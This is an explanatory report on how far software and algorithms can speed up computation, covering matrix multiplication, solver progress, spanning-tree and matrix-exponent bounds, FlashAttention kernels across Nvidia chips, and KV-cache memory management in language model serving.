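Python is slow here because it interprets each instruction as the program runs, whereas a compiler translates C into machine code beforehand. Reordering the loops left the arithmetic unchanged but made the program read numbers in the order they are stored in memory. Using all 18 of the machine's processor cores instead of one gave the largest speedup. Divide-and-conquer splits the matrices into blocks small enough to stay in the fast memory near the cores, and a vector instruction applies one operation to several numbers at once.

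Altogether the program became 53,292 times faster and reached 41.7% of the machine's peak speed, so perfect code could have made it at most another 2.4 times faster. Intel's own library reached 40.1% on the same task, and FastCode (2024), in a later version of the slides, calls the two competitive. Some of the remaining gap may be start-up time, because each program ran the multiplication only once and, according to the MIT slides, the first call is slower than later ones.

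Whether returns diminished depends on the unit of measurement. The last step has the smallest speedup factor in the table, but it added 18 percentage points to the share of peak performance, more than any earlier step.

Most of the 53,292-fold speedup reflects how slow the starting point was. Leiserson (2018), in *Introduction & Matrix Multiplication*, describes performance as a currency that programmers spend on other things they want, such as clarity or portability. Programs in plain Python give up a great deal of performance. Measured against C compiled with optimisations on, the same final program is about 140 times faster.

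The total speedup also depends on the chip. PyPy's *Repeating a Matrix Multiplication Benchmark* (2018) tested smaller matrices on an old two-core processor, where the tuned library NumPy ran about 3,000 times as fast as standard Python. The writer attributed the smaller gain to the older chip, which had a ninth as many cores.

### How often algorithms improve

All nine versions in the table do the same arithmetic, but a better algorithm does less of it, and the speedup can be far larger. The maximum subarray problem, for example, is to find the stretch of neighbouring entries with the largest sum in a list of n numbers, some of them negative. The obvious method adds up every stretch, which takes about n³ steps. The best method goes through the list once, keeping track of the largest sum that ends at the current entry, and takes about n steps.

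For a list of a million numbers, that is a trillion-fold improvement. The Computing Community Consortium (2024) compares it with a gain of about 30,000-fold from hardware over thirty years. For a list of a thousand numbers, the same discovery gives only a million-fold improvement, because the gain grows with the size of the problem.

No similar speed-up is possible for this problem again. A correct algorithm has to look at every number, since any number it skipped might have changed the answer, so it needs at least about n steps for n numbers. Computer scientists call this linear time, and it is the simplest example of a proved floor on running time.

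Sherry and Thompson (2021), in *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve*, measured how common such gains are. They grouped algorithms that solve the same problem into families. An earlier draft, *Measuring the Pace of Innovation*, gives the example of sorting, a family of 25 algorithms. The data came from 57 textbooks and nearly 1,140 research papers, according to their brief on the study (Sherry and Thompson, 2022).

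About half of the families had improved little or not at all, while 14% had improved so much that people could use them in entirely new ways. For problems of moderate size, between 30% and 43% of families had gained at least as much from better algorithms as from better hardware.

A family might stop improving because it has reached its floor or because nobody has had a better idea. The percentages don't distinguish between these explanations, so we can't infer from them how often a plateau is permanent.

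### Linear and integer programming

Solvers for planning problems have one of the longest and best-measured records of improvement. Linear programming finds the best value of a simple sum, such as a factory's total profit, within limits on other simple sums, such as the hours and materials used. Mixed-integer programming also requires some quantities, such as the number of planes an airline flies, to be whole numbers, which makes the problems much harder to solve.

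Progress in mixed-integer programming is easy to track because companies sold successive releases of the same solvers, which researchers can run on one machine. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) reports that, on fixed hardware, speed on 1,892 mixed-integer problems doubled every 13 months for 21 years. That comes to a speedup of almost 700,000 times.

*The Discrete Dantzig Selector* (2015), a statistics paper that uses these solvers, cites similar estimates. Software improvements made the solvers about 780,000 times faster between 1991 and 2015, and hardware improvements made them about 570,000 times faster between 1993 and 2015. Multiplied together, these gains would cut a 14,000-year calculation to about a second.

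Gains were much smaller in a later comparison. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) describes work by Koch and colleagues (2022), who tested solvers from around 2001 against solvers from 2020. They found that hardware had become about 20 times faster, while algorithms had improved about 9-fold for linear programming and 50-fold for mixed-integer programming. A 50-fold gain over that period is a doubling roughly every three and a half years, compared with every 15 months in the 1991 to 2015 estimate.

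It is unclear how much of this apparent slowdown is real, because both estimates understate progress. Koch and colleagues warned that their figures do so considerably. New solvers finish many problems in seconds that the old ones could not solve in any reasonable time, and nobody can calculate a speed-up without a time for the old solver. The tests behind the 13-month figure cut off slow runs at a time limit, which made the early solvers look faster than they were.

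The gains came from many separate techniques. *The Discrete Dantzig Selector* credits several, including cutting planes (extra constraints that rule out fractional answers), better heuristics, and preprocessing that simplifies a problem before the solver starts. Averaging over many problems of different difficulty also made progress look smoother than it was on any one problem.

Better theoretical guarantees were not the main cause. The ellipsoid method provably solves any linear program in a time that grows only as a fixed power of the problem's size, but *The Mathematics of László Lovász* (2023) reports that no version of it has performed satisfactorily in practice. Solvers instead rely heavily on the dual simplex algorithm, which lacks that guarantee but is usually very fast.

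### Spanning trees reach linear time

Suppose a company wants to connect a set of towns by cable and knows the cost of every possible link. The cheapest set of links that connects all the towns is called a minimum spanning tree. With n towns and m possible links, an algorithm has to consider all m costs, so linear time here means time proportional to m.

Otakar Borůvka's 1926 method needs up to about 2m × log2(n) comparisons between costs. By 2000, theorists had an algorithm whose running time was proportional to m × α, where α is a function of m and n that grows very slowly. Cristian notes in *Can We Compute the Minimum Spanning Tree in Linear Time?* that α is at most 4 for any network that could physically exist. A 1995 method that makes random choices had already achieved linear time on average, but nobody could prove that a method without randomness would do as well.

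In *An Optimal Minimum Spanning Tree Algorithm*, Pettie and Ramachandran (1999) then presented an algorithm that was provably as fast as any could be, up to a constant factor. They showed that its running time was proportional to the smallest number of comparisons any method needs, but that number was unknown, so they did not know how fast the algorithm was.

On 23 November 2026, Khanna, Putterman and Song proved in *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree* that the number is proportional to m. They wrote that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported that month in a blog post, *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. The model was OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. The proof implies that Pettie and Ramachandran's algorithm had always taken linear time, so software had reached this floor 27 years before anyone could prove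 it.

"Linear" still allows any constant multiple of m. Within days, a preprint by Eriksson gave an explicit guarantee of 944m comparisons. Bosagh Zadeh (2026), in *Lowerbound for Minimum Spanning Tree*, used OpenAI's ChatGPT and Codex to help cut this to 5.824m. The old lower bound was m/2, because every link has to appear in some comparison and each comparison covers only two. A link whose cost was never compared could be the cheapest or the most expensive. Bosagh Zadeh raised this bound by proving that some networks require more than 1.641m comparisons. Further improvements can therefore reduce the worst-case number of comparisons by at most a factor of 3.55.

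Users are unlikely to notice any of this. On a network with a million towns and ten million links, the new bound guarantees at most about 58 million comparisons. Bosagh Zadeh's table of earlier methods includes a 2012 version of the decades-old Prim's algorithm, and the formula listed for it guarantees at most about 57 million on the same network. These counts also leave out all the work between comparisons, some of which the new algorithm does by exhaustive search.

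### The exponent of matrix multiplication

The product of two matrices with n rows and columns has n² entries, so any method needs at least about n² steps. The schoolbook method takes n³ multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply two-by-two matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. Since the entries can themselves be matrices, the same trick works again inside each block. Doubling n then multiplies the work by seven, and the total grows as n^2.81.

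Theorists call the lowest achievable power the exponent of matrix multiplication. Over decades they lowered the best known value to 2.371339, mostly by refining one approach, the laser method. Later gains have been tiny. In August 2026, Dupont, Eisenberger and colleagues reached 2.371177 with an AI system that improves programs (*Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve*). In October, *A faster matrix multiplication algorithm through structured optimization* (2026) lowered this by about another 0.00002.

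OpenAI started from a different idea, multiplying polynomials, and brought the exponent down to 2.258 in late September and to 9/4 (2.25) on 2 October. *Multiplying matrices via polynomials* (Amanov, van den Berg and Zuiddam, 2026) explains why polynomials help. Multiplying two polynomials with ten coefficients each takes 100 multiplications if done term by term. But the product has only 19 coefficients, so its values at 19 points determine it, and each value takes one multiplication (not counting multiplication by fixed constants). OpenAI's proof relates matrix products to polynomial products in a way that carries over part of this saving.

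Amanov and colleagues also proved that no combination of these ingredients can give an exponent below 9/4. That limit applied to only one method, so a new method might have gone lower, just as polynomials had improved on the laser method. On 24 November OpenAI proved that the exponent is exactly 9/4, so no method can go lower.

Maier (2026) outlines the argument in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*. If an algorithm had an exponent below 9/4, it could be used to repeatedly shrink a network that checks whether all the items in a list are different, until the network was smaller than a separate proof allows. OpenAI wrote the result in the proof-checking language Lean. Go Check Yourself independently rebuilt that version, and it passed two different checking programs (*GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge*, 2026).

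Many researchers had expected the exponent of matrix multiplication to be 2. "I want the exponent to be two because it's beautiful," Chris Umans of the California Institute of Technology said in Quanta Magazine's *Mathematicians Inch Closer to Matrix Multiplication Goal* (2021), though he admitted that scientific and wishful thinking were hard to tell apart. A forecaster would have overestimated progress by trusting that hope and underestimated it by extrapolating the laser method's flattening curve.

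Lower bounds as informative as this one are rare. Before November, the best lower bounds for matrix multiplication were constant multiples of n², such as 2.5n², so an exponent of 2 remained possible. Checking a list for repeated items is another example. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem*, reports that OpenAI's paper contains the first proof that circuits for this task must grow faster than the list itself. Earlier proofs for problems of this kind had established only linear lower bounds.

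### Why better exponents seldom make programs faster

An exponent describes how the amount of computation grows as matrices become arbitrarily large. It leaves out constant factors, which are enormous for the algorithms with the record exponents. The encyclopaedia entry *Matrix multiplication algorithm* says that matrices would have to be "astronomically large" before one family of these algorithms made a noticeable difference to the running time.

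OpenAI's original proof of the 9/4 upper bound does not supply an algorithm. *What the Machine Invented* (2026), a survey of OpenAI's results, calls the proof non-constructive and notes that it gives "no competitive finite matrix size". *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (2026) has since given an explicit algorithm with the same exponent, but this result also describes only how the number of operations grows with matrix size.

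The late improvements would have been negligible even without overheads. For matrices with 4,096 rows, lowering the exponent from 2.371339 to 2.371177 reduces n raised to the exponent by 0.13%. Lowering the exponent further to 2.25 reduces it by a factor of 2.7, but the operation count falls by that much only if the constant factor stays the same.

Memory is the other obstacle. Strassen's method is simple enough to use, but each round replaces one of eight block multiplications with extra block additions, bringing the total number of additions to 18. Additions do little arithmetic for each number they fetch, so they are memory-bound. For matrices with 4,096 rows of 16-bit numbers, one round saves about 8 microseconds of arithmetic on a B200 running at its peak rates. The additions take about 57 microseconds if each one reads its inputs from main memory and writes its result back. The method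 breaks even only at around 30,000 rows. Engineers can lower that threshold by merging additions with other steps, but the schoolbook method, cut into blocks that fit in fast memory, remains hard to beat.

The proved lower bound for matrix multiplication is far below current practice. According to Maier, OpenAI's paper shows that multiplying two n-by-n matrices takes at least n^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions, although the Lean version covers only the exponent, not the factor of 1/2. For matrices with 4,096 rows, the bound is 67 million, about a thousandth of the 69 billion multiplications in the schoolbook method. Nobody knows an algorithm that comes close to the bound at that size, or whether one exists.

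### Exact answers and trained models

The limits on execution apply directly to AI. Typical training runs use about the same share of their chips' peak speed as the final program in the MIT slides, so they have about as much room as that program to get faster through better code.

The floors on algorithms are harder to apply to language models, because they concern problems with exact answers. A minimum spanning tree must have the lowest possible total weight, and the 9/4 result is about computing every entry of a matrix product exactly. Language models don't need exact products, so their developers can give up some accuracy to reduce compute, which an exact algorithm doesn't allow. They can round the numbers, make the matrices smaller or skip some multiplications, and then check whether the model still works well enough. DistilBERT, for example, is slightly less capable than the model it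 was distilled from but uses much less compute.

Sherry and Thompson left such cases out of their study for this reason. In their 2022 brief, they say that some popular benchmarks of progress lack either a mathematically defined problem or answers that anyone can verify as optimal. Without a defined problem, nobody can prove a lower bound. The need to read the input is also little help in setting one, because nobody has proved how much training data a capable model needs, and developers can often use less if they choose it better.

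Mixed-integer programming is probably the closest of these precedents for AI. Researchers measured its progress on collections of test problems, companies had a commercial reason to keep funding it, and the gains came from many techniques whose effects multiplied. These gains continued for more than two decades. But mixed-integer solvers are one of the most successful cases on record, and about half of the algorithm families that Sherry and Thompson examined barely improved.

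## Attention kernels: tuning one operation towards the chip's limit, 2022 to 2026

Attention is a good test of how execution gains run out because engineers can calculate the chip's limit and have spent years approaching it. The FlashAttention kernel has gone through four versions since 2022, on three generations of Nvidia chips, and each version has a paper reporting its speed. Another kernel, from September 2026, came with a count of the clock cycles the chip still wastes.

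### The table of scores

Attention lets a language model draw on other tokens when it processes a given one. For each token, the model computes three lists of numbers, usually 64 or 128 long: a query, a key and a value. The dot product of one token's query with another's key gives a score for how relevant the second token is to the first. Softmax turns each token's scores into weights that sum to one, and the token's output is the weighted average of all the values. A model does this many times in parallel units called heads, each with its own queries, keys and values.

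With N tokens, each head has N² scores, so doubling the length of the text makes the table of scores four times as large. For a text of 1,024 tokens, where each token's query is a list of 64 numbers, the table of scores is 16 times as large as the table of queries.

Standard attention code used a separate kernel for each step. The first multiplied the queries by the keys and wrote the scores to the GPU's main memory. The second read the scores back and wrote the softmax weights, and the third read the weights and multiplied them by the values. The chip therefore wrote and reread two large tables, the scores and the weights, to produce an output no larger than the queries.

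Dao, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *FlashAttention*, measured how much data standard attention moved and how long it took on an A100, the generation before the H100. For 1,024-token texts and a model the size of GPT-2 medium, an early OpenAI language model, it moved 40.3 gigabytes and took 41.7 milliseconds. These figures cover the forward pass, which computes the output, and the backward pass, which computes how training should adjust the model. An A100's memory delivers at most 2 terabytes per second, so moving that much data takes at least 20 milliseconds, however fast the arithmetic is.

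### Version 1: the running softmax

The remedy was to work on one small block of the table at a time. The kernel loads a block of queries, keys and values into the fast memory next to the arithmetic units, computes their scores, uses the scores immediately and then discards them. Engineers already used this technique, called tiling, for matrix multiplication.

Softmax makes tiling difficult. Each weight is the exponential of a score divided by the sum of the exponentials in the whole row, and the kernel can't compute that sum until it reaches the last block. It also needs the row's largest score, because the exponential of a large score can overflow (e^89 is too big for a standard 32-bit floating-point number). Programs prevent this by first subtracting the largest score from every score in the row, which divides all the exponentials by the same factor and leaves the weights unchanged.

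The running softmax, a technique from 2018, avoids the problem by using provisional totals. For each row, the kernel keeps the largest score so far and running sums of the exponentials and the weighted values. If a later block contains a larger score, the kernel scales both sums down to match the new maximum before adding to them.

Suppose a token's scores are 1, 3, 4 and 2, and the values are the single numbers 10, 20, 30 and 40. With powers of two in place of powers of e, to keep the arithmetic simple, the exponentials are 2, 8, 16 and 4, which add up to 30. The output is (2 × 10 + 8 × 20 + 16 × 30 + 4 × 40) / 30, or 27.33. A kernel that sees only two scores at a time can reach the same answer:

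| Step | Largest score | Sum of exponentials | Weighted sum of values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block 1 (scores 1 and 3) | 3 | 0.25 + 1 = 1.25 | 0.25 × 10 + 1 × 20 = 22.5 |
| Rescale by 2^(3−4) = 0.5 | 4 | 0.625 | 11.25 |
| Add block 2 (scores 4 and 2) | 4 | 0.625 + 1 + 0.25 = 1.875 | 11.25 + 1 × 30 + 0.25 × 40 = 51.25 |

Dividing 51.25 by 1.875 gives 27.33 again.

In the GPT-2 test, this cut memory traffic from 40.3 gigabytes to 4.4 and the time from 41.7 milliseconds to 7.3. The kernel was nearly six times as fast even though it did 13% more arithmetic. The extra arithmetic comes from the backward pass, which recomputes the scores because that is quicker than fetching them from memory.

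Dao and colleagues also proved a limit on this approach. Their kernel's memory traffic grows in proportion to N²d²/M, where d is the length of each query and M is the size of the fast memory, and no exact method can improve on that growth rate for every size of fast memory. In their tests, larger blocks reduced traffic, but this made the forward pass faster only up to a block size of about 256. Beyond that, other factors such as arithmetic limited the speed.

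### Version 2: dividing up the work

An A100 can multiply matrices of 16-bit numbers at up to 312 trillion FLOP/s. *FlashAttention-2* (Dao, 2023) reports that the first version of FlashAttention reached 30–50% of that in the forward pass and 25–35% in the backward pass, whereas well-tuned matrix multiplication reaches 80–90%. The kernel divided the work in a way that left much of the chip idle.

The A100 has 108 multiprocessors, which are small processors that work in parallel. Version 1 gave each head of each text to a single multiprocessor, so two long texts with 16 heads would use only 32 of them. Version 2 also splits each text into blocks of queries and spreads these across the multiprocessors. Dao credits this idea to Phil Tillet, who had used it in an earlier implementation.

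Dao also changed how work is divided inside each multiprocessor. Version 1 split the keys and values between four groups of threads, so each group computed part of the answer for every query, and the groups had to exchange and add up their parts. Version 2 splits the queries instead, so each group can finish its own rows alone.

The remaining change reduced the arithmetic outside the matrix multiplications. The A100 has special units for multiplying matrices and performs other arithmetic at only 19.5 trillion FLOP/s, so each of those other operations takes 16 times as long as one in a matrix multiplication. Version 1 divided its output by the running sum after every block, whereas version 2 divides once, at the end, as in the example above.

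Version 2 was about twice as fast as version 1. At best, it reached 73% of the A100's peak in the forward pass (230 trillion FLOP/s) and 63% in the backward pass. Matching the speed of the best matrix multiplication would have made the forward pass at most 23% faster.

### Version 3: overlapping the steps on Hopper chips

The A100's successor, Nvidia's Hopper-generation H100, has a peak of 989 trillion FLOP/s, more than three times as high. When Dao ran version 2 on it unchanged, the code reached only 335 trillion, about a third of the peak. He predicted that using the chip's new instructions would make it another 1.5 to 2 times faster.

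*FlashAttention-3* (Shah, Bikshandi and colleagues, 2024) reported a speedup of 1.5 to 2.0 times in the forward pass. Dao's forecast was accurate because he could compare his kernel's speed with the chip's known peak.

Most of the work on version 3 went into exponentials. With queries of 128 numbers, attention needs 512 FLOP of matrix multiplication for each exponential. The H100's matrix units are about 256 times as fast as its exponential units, so the exponentials take about half as long as the multiplications. If the chip did them one after the other, the matrix units would be idle for a third of the time.

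The H100 can run both kinds of unit at once, but each block's softmax depends on that block's scores, and the multiplication by the values uses the softmax weights. Version 3 therefore splits the work between two groups of threads. While one group computes softmax for its block, the other multiplies matrices for a different block, and then they swap. In one test this raised the speed from 570 trillion FLOP/s to between 620 and 640 trillion. Each group also starts on the next block's scores before finishing the current block's softmax.

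Shah and colleagues tested the overlap's effect by removing parts of it. On texts of 8,448 tokens, the full kernel ran at 661 trillion FLOP/s. Its speed fell to 582 trillion without the overlap within groups, and to 570 trillion without specialised roles for the groups. Version 3's best result with 16-bit numbers was 740 trillion, 75% of the H100's peak for that format.

### Version 4: exponentials and on-chip memory on Blackwell chips

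The B200, from the Blackwell generation, multiplies matrices more than twice as fast as the H100. Each of its multiprocessors still computes only 16 exponentials per clock cycle and reads 128 bytes per cycle from its shared memory (the fast on-chip memory that holds the blocks). Zadouri, Hoehnerbach and colleagues (2026), in *FlashAttention-4*, counted the cycles that each resource needs for one block of the score table:

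| Resource | Forward pass, 256 × 128 scores | Backward pass, 128 × 128 scores |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix multiplication | 2,048 | 2,560 |
| Exponentials | 2,048 | 1,024 |
| Shared memory | 1,536 | 3,328 |

On an H100, the multiplications in the forward pass would take 4,096 cycles, twice as long as the exponentials. On a B200 the two take equally long, so the kernel has to overlap them almost perfectly. In the backward pass, shared-memory access takes 30% longer than the multiplications, so even perfect overlap would leave the matrix units idle 23% of the time.

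Version 4 eases the load on the exponential units by computing 10–25% of the exponentials on the general arithmetic units. It splits 2^x into a whole power of two, which only requires changing a few bits of the stored number, and a fractional power, which it approximates with a polynomial. For a fraction f between 0 and 1, the polynomial is

1 + 0.6951f + 0.2276f² + 0.0771f³

For 2^0.5, the polynomial gives 1.4141, and the true value is 1.4142. The kernel then rounds the result to 16 bits, which can introduce an error more than forty times larger than the polynomial's.

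Version 4 also skips most of the rescaling in the running softmax, and rescales only when the largest score has risen enough to change the exponentials by a factor of more than 256. In the earlier example the largest score rises from 3 to 4, which changes the exponentials by a factor of only two, so version 4 would go on subtracting 3. The sums would end at 3.75 and 102.5, and dividing the second by the first still gives 27.33.

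For the backward pass, Zadouri and colleagues used a new Blackwell feature that lets two multiprocessors share a multiplication, each loading half of one of the inputs. This cut the time for shared memory from 3,328 cycles to 2,688, which is 5% more than the multiplications need. A blog post also titled *FlashAttention-4* compares the job to fitting an oversized rug into a room, because fixing one bottleneck exposes another.

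Version 4 reached a forward speed of up to 1,613 trillion FLOP/s, or 71% of the B200's peak. It was up to 1.3 times as fast as cuDNN, Nvidia's own library, at the time. Nvidia has since adopted many of the same techniques, and newer versions of cuDNN run at about the same speed as version 4.

### Four versions compared

These are the best 16-bit speeds from the papers, in trillions of FLOP/s. Dao gives version 1's results only as shares of the peak, so its speeds here are calculated from those shares. The 335 for version 2 on the H100 covers the forward and backward passes, while the other rows cover only the forward pass.

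| Version | Chip | Chip's peak | Best speed | Share of peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (2022) | A100 | 312 | 94–156 | 30–50% |
| 2 (2023) | A100 | 312 | 230 | 73% |
| 2 (2023) | H100 | 989 | 335 | 34% |
| 3 (2024) | H100 | 989 | 740 | 75% |
| 4 (2026) | B200 | 2,250 | 1,613 | 71% |

On each chip, the best version of the kernel has levelled off at a little under three quarters of the chip's peak speed. Between versions 2 and 4, the kernel's best speed and the chips' peak speed both rose sevenfold, so the software used no larger a share of that peak in 2026 than in 2023.

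Engineers still had to rewrite the kernel for each new chip. Version 2's share of peak speed halved when it moved to the H100, and version 3 does not run on the B200. Each new chip opened a gap between actual and peak speed, which engineers then narrowed. Progress therefore followed a series of S-curves, each flattening below its own chip's peak. If Nvidia stopped raising peak speed, software could add little beyond the gains still available on the latest chip.

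### The fixed-shift kernel of 2026

Stashuk, Yu and Shah (2026), in *Efficient FlashAttention on Blackwell via Fixed-Shift Softmax and Persistent Scheduling*, found some further gains on that last curve for the B200 at 16-bit precision. Shah also worked on versions 3 and 4 of FlashAttention.

Stashuk and colleagues drop the running maximum from their kernel. Softmax gives the same weights whatever constant the kernel subtracts from a row's scores, provided no number becomes too large or too small to store. They therefore fix the constant before the kernel starts, so the kernel never has to rescale its sums. They also build the exponentials directly from the bits of 16-bit numbers, with a small correction, without using the exponential units.

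They do this for dense attention, in which every token attends to every other, as in BERT. Language models that write text use causal attention, in which each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens. For most causal cases, the kernel takes its constant from the first block of each row, checks that later numbers stay in range, and recomputes any part of the table that fails the check. It still uses the exponential units in these cases.

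Stashuk and colleagues found that this kernel was on average 7.3% faster than version 4 across 24 cases, which covered six text lengths from 1,024 to 32,768 tokens. Dense attention was 13.0% faster in the forward pass and 10.4% faster in the backward pass. Causal attention was 8.0% faster in the backward pass but 1.5% slower in the forward pass.

Some of the speed comes from a less accurate calculation. The worst-case error in the training adjustments for the queries was 1.5%, compared with 0.24% for version 4. Every case passed the team's accuracy test, but the test used random numbers rather than data from a real model.

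The two kernels also started up through different software, which could have affected the timings. A difference in start-up time is unlikely to explain the gain in the dense forward pass, which was about 13% at every length. It would have mattered far more for the shortest text, which took about 0.2 milliseconds, than for the longest, which took more than 5. Stashuk and colleagues have not yet measured how much each of their changes contributed.

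### Why a chip can be 96% busy at half its peak speed

A profile of the dense forward pass showed that, for each block of work, the matrix units were busy for about 2,048 of 2,125 cycles, or 96% of the time. Removing the other 77 cycles would make the kernel only about 3.7% faster.

The new kernel's best speed suggests much more room. It reached 1,787 trillion FLOP/s, which is 79% of the B200's peak, and perfect use of that peak would be a gain of 26%. The two estimates differ because the peak assumes a particular clock speed:

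8,192 FLOP per cycle × 148 multiprocessors × 1,850 million cycles per second ≈ 2,250 trillion FLOP/s

The share of busy cycles doesn't depend on clock speed, but FLOP/s does. Matrix units that are busy nearly all the time use a lot of power, and a GPU slows its clock when it reaches its power limit. If the matrix units were as busy in the fastest run as in the profile, the chip averaged about 1,530 MHz instead of 1,850. On that assumption, most of the missing 21% came from the slower clock, and less than 4 percentage points came from idle cycles.

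Tests at different power limits also support this. The fastest run had a limit of 1,000 watts. In a separate set of dense forward tests at 750 watts, the new kernel averaged 1,128 trillion FLOP/s, half of the nominal peak. Version 4 averaged 1,508 trillion at 1,000 watts and 988 trillion at 750, so it was about a third slower when the power limit was a quarter lower. The two sets of tests used different batches and text lengths, which may account for part of the difference.

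The profile also came from a run at 750 watts, and the records conflict on whether the team had locked the clock at 1,965 MHz for those tests. The chip cannot have held that clock speed with its matrix units 96% busy, because it would have run at almost 2,300 trillion FLOP/s, about twice the average the team measured.

The 3.7% limit therefore assumes a fixed clock speed and a fixed amount of matrix arithmetic. A cooler-running kernel or a higher power limit could raise the clock speed, and a method that skipped part of the score table or used fewer bits could reduce the arithmetic. Rearranging the same calculation to fill idle cycles can barely speed up this pass any further.

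### The backward pass and causal attention

The profile covers the easiest case. A backward pass has five matrix multiplications, compared with two in the forward pass, and more complicated dependencies between them. Two of the five need a result that the kernel can compute only after it has finished two others. The B200 has dedicated on-chip memory for intermediate results, but at this size it has room for only four blocks of them. Running totals occupy two of these spaces throughout, so the other results must use the remaining two at different times. The kernel can overwrite a result only after every step that needs it has read it.

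Stashuk and colleagues profiled an earlier version of their backward kernel and found that the matrix units were active 75.3% of the time. Perfectly overlapping the other work with the multiplications would have made that version up to a third faster. They have since sped up the kernel, and they estimate that shared-memory access now takes 2,456 cycles, slightly less than the 2,560 for the multiplications. Most of the remaining delays come from steps waiting for one another's results, which can't be predicted by dividing the amount of work by the hardware's speed. The best dense backward speed, 1,454 trillion FLOP/s, is 65% of the nominal peak.

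In causal attention, each token attends only to itself and the tokens before it, so blocks of queries late in a text need far more work than early ones. If the chip starts with the short blocks, most of its multiprocessors finish early and sit idle while the last few long ones run. Versions 3 and 4 start with the longest blocks, which made ordinary causal attention 4–8% faster on an H200 (a Hopper chip with more memory).

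Short rows also give the kernel little other work to do while it waits for softmax. At 1,024 tokens, the new kernel's causal forward pass ran at 692 trillion FLOP/s, 31% of the peak, but at 32,768 tokens it ran at 1,489 trillion, 66% of the peak. The kernel wastes some arithmetic too, because blocks on the edge of the allowed region contain scores that the model must ignore. Skipping the blocks entirely outside that region removes 10% of the multiplications at 1,024 tokens, but only 3% at 4,096.

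Most language models train with causal attention, and training needs both the forward and backward passes. Engineers therefore have more left to gain on causal attention in training than the 3.7% figure suggests, especially on short texts. But attention is only a small part of a run on short texts, so Amdahl's law limits how much time a faster kernel can save.

### The next chip

Nvidia's B300 and GB300, the successors to the B200, compute exponentials twice as fast. In the cycle count for the forward pass, this cuts the exponentials from 2,048 cycles to 1,024, while the multiplications still take 2,048. Avoiding the exponential units should therefore save much less time than on the B200.

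Tests on a GB300 support this. In the forward pass, Stashuk and colleagues' kernel was only 1.2% faster than version 4 on causal attention, and their averages imply that it was about 1% slower on dense attention. The same approach had gained 13% on the B200. The backward pass still gained about 10% on the GB300, though some of its results failed the accuracy checks there.

The bottleneck may return to exponentials. *Attn-QAT* (2026), a paper on four-bit attention, predicted that Nvidia's next generation, Rubin, would multiply matrices faster than the B200 but compute standard exponentials no faster than the B300. If multiplication speeds up enough, exponentials will again take at least as long as the multiplications, and techniques that stopped helping on the GB300 could become worthwhile again.

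## Memory management: paging, sharing and compressing a model's stored context

Writing a reply is usually memory-bound, because the GPU has to reread the model's parameters and KV cache for every new token. The KV cache holds the keys and values of all earlier tokens. Serving software keeps these in the GPU's memory because recomputing them each time would take far longer.

### The size of the cache

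A language model passes each token through a stack of layers, and every layer has its own attention heads. For each token, the number of bytes in the cache is

2 × layers × KV heads × head width × bytes per number

The factor of 2 accounts for one key and one value. KV heads are the heads with their own keys and values, and head width is the length of each key or value.

A model with 80 layers, 8 KV heads, a head width of 128 and 16-bit (two-byte) numbers needs 327,680 bytes, or 320 KiB (1 KiB is 1,024 bytes), per token of stored context. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025), from the Chinese AI developer DeepSeek, gives 327 KB for the open model Qwen-2.5 72B. At that rate, a text of 131,072 tokens, about as long as a novel, takes up 40 GiB (43 GB).

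The cache limits how many users one chip can serve. *Efficient Memory Management for Large Language Model Serving with PagedAttention* (Kwon, Li and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of OPT-13B, a 13-billion-parameter model, on an A100 with 40 GB of memory. The parameters take up 26 GB and leave about 12 GB for the cache. Each token needs 800 KiB of cache, so a request at the model's maximum length of 2,048 tokens needs about 1.6 GB, and the chip has room for only seven such requests at once.

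Seven users are far fewer than the 280 or so needed to keep a B200's arithmetic units busy. If 280 users of the 80-layer model each had 8,192 tokens of context, their caches would take up 700 GiB, several times what a B200 can hold.

Large caches are also slow to read. A GPU can read the parameters once for a whole batch of users, but it has to read each user's cache separately. A B200 takes 5.4 milliseconds to read a 40 GiB cache, so it could generate at most 186 tokens per second for that user, even if everything else took no time.

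### Paging and duplicate copies

Older serving programs stored each request's cache in one continuous block of memory. Because the length of a reply wasn't known in advance, they reserved enough space for the longest one allowed. If the limit was 2,048 tokens and a request ended after 200, about nine tenths of its space went unused. Requests with different limits also left gaps between them that were too small for other requests to use. Kwon and colleagues found that only 20.4% to 38.2% of the cache memory in these programs held actual keys and values.

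Their remedy, PagedAttention, is based on how operating systems manage memory. It divides the cache into small blocks that each hold a fixed number of tokens. The blocks can be anywhere in memory because a table records their locations, and the program assigns a request a new block only when its last one is full. Space can therefore be wasted only in a request's last block. With 16 tokens to a block, that is at most 15 tokens' worth, however long the text is.

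In practice the waste was under 4%, according to *vLLM*, the post in which Kwon, Li and colleagues introduced their serving program of the same name. Raising the useful share of memory from 20–38% to 96% makes room for 2.5 to 4.7 times as many tokens. In tests, vLLM handled two to four times as many requests as the best earlier systems without slowing replies.

Better packing can free little more memory. If 96% of the memory already holds useful data, perfect packing would make room for only about 4% more.

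Paging also lets requests share blocks. When a user asks for several answers to one prompt, vLLM stores the prompt's keys and values once and points each answer's table at them. It copies a shared block only when it has to write one answer's data there. For methods that produce many candidate answers at once, sharing cut memory use by up to 55%, enough for 2.2 times as many requests.

Two requests can share blocks only where their texts are identical from the first token onwards, because a token's keys and values depend on everything before it. A company whose chatbot starts every conversation with the same long instructions can save a lot of memory this way, but unrelated conversations have nothing to share. If a hundred users have the same instructions, the program can store them once instead of a hundred times, after which sharing can save no more memory on those instructions because no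 duplicates remain.

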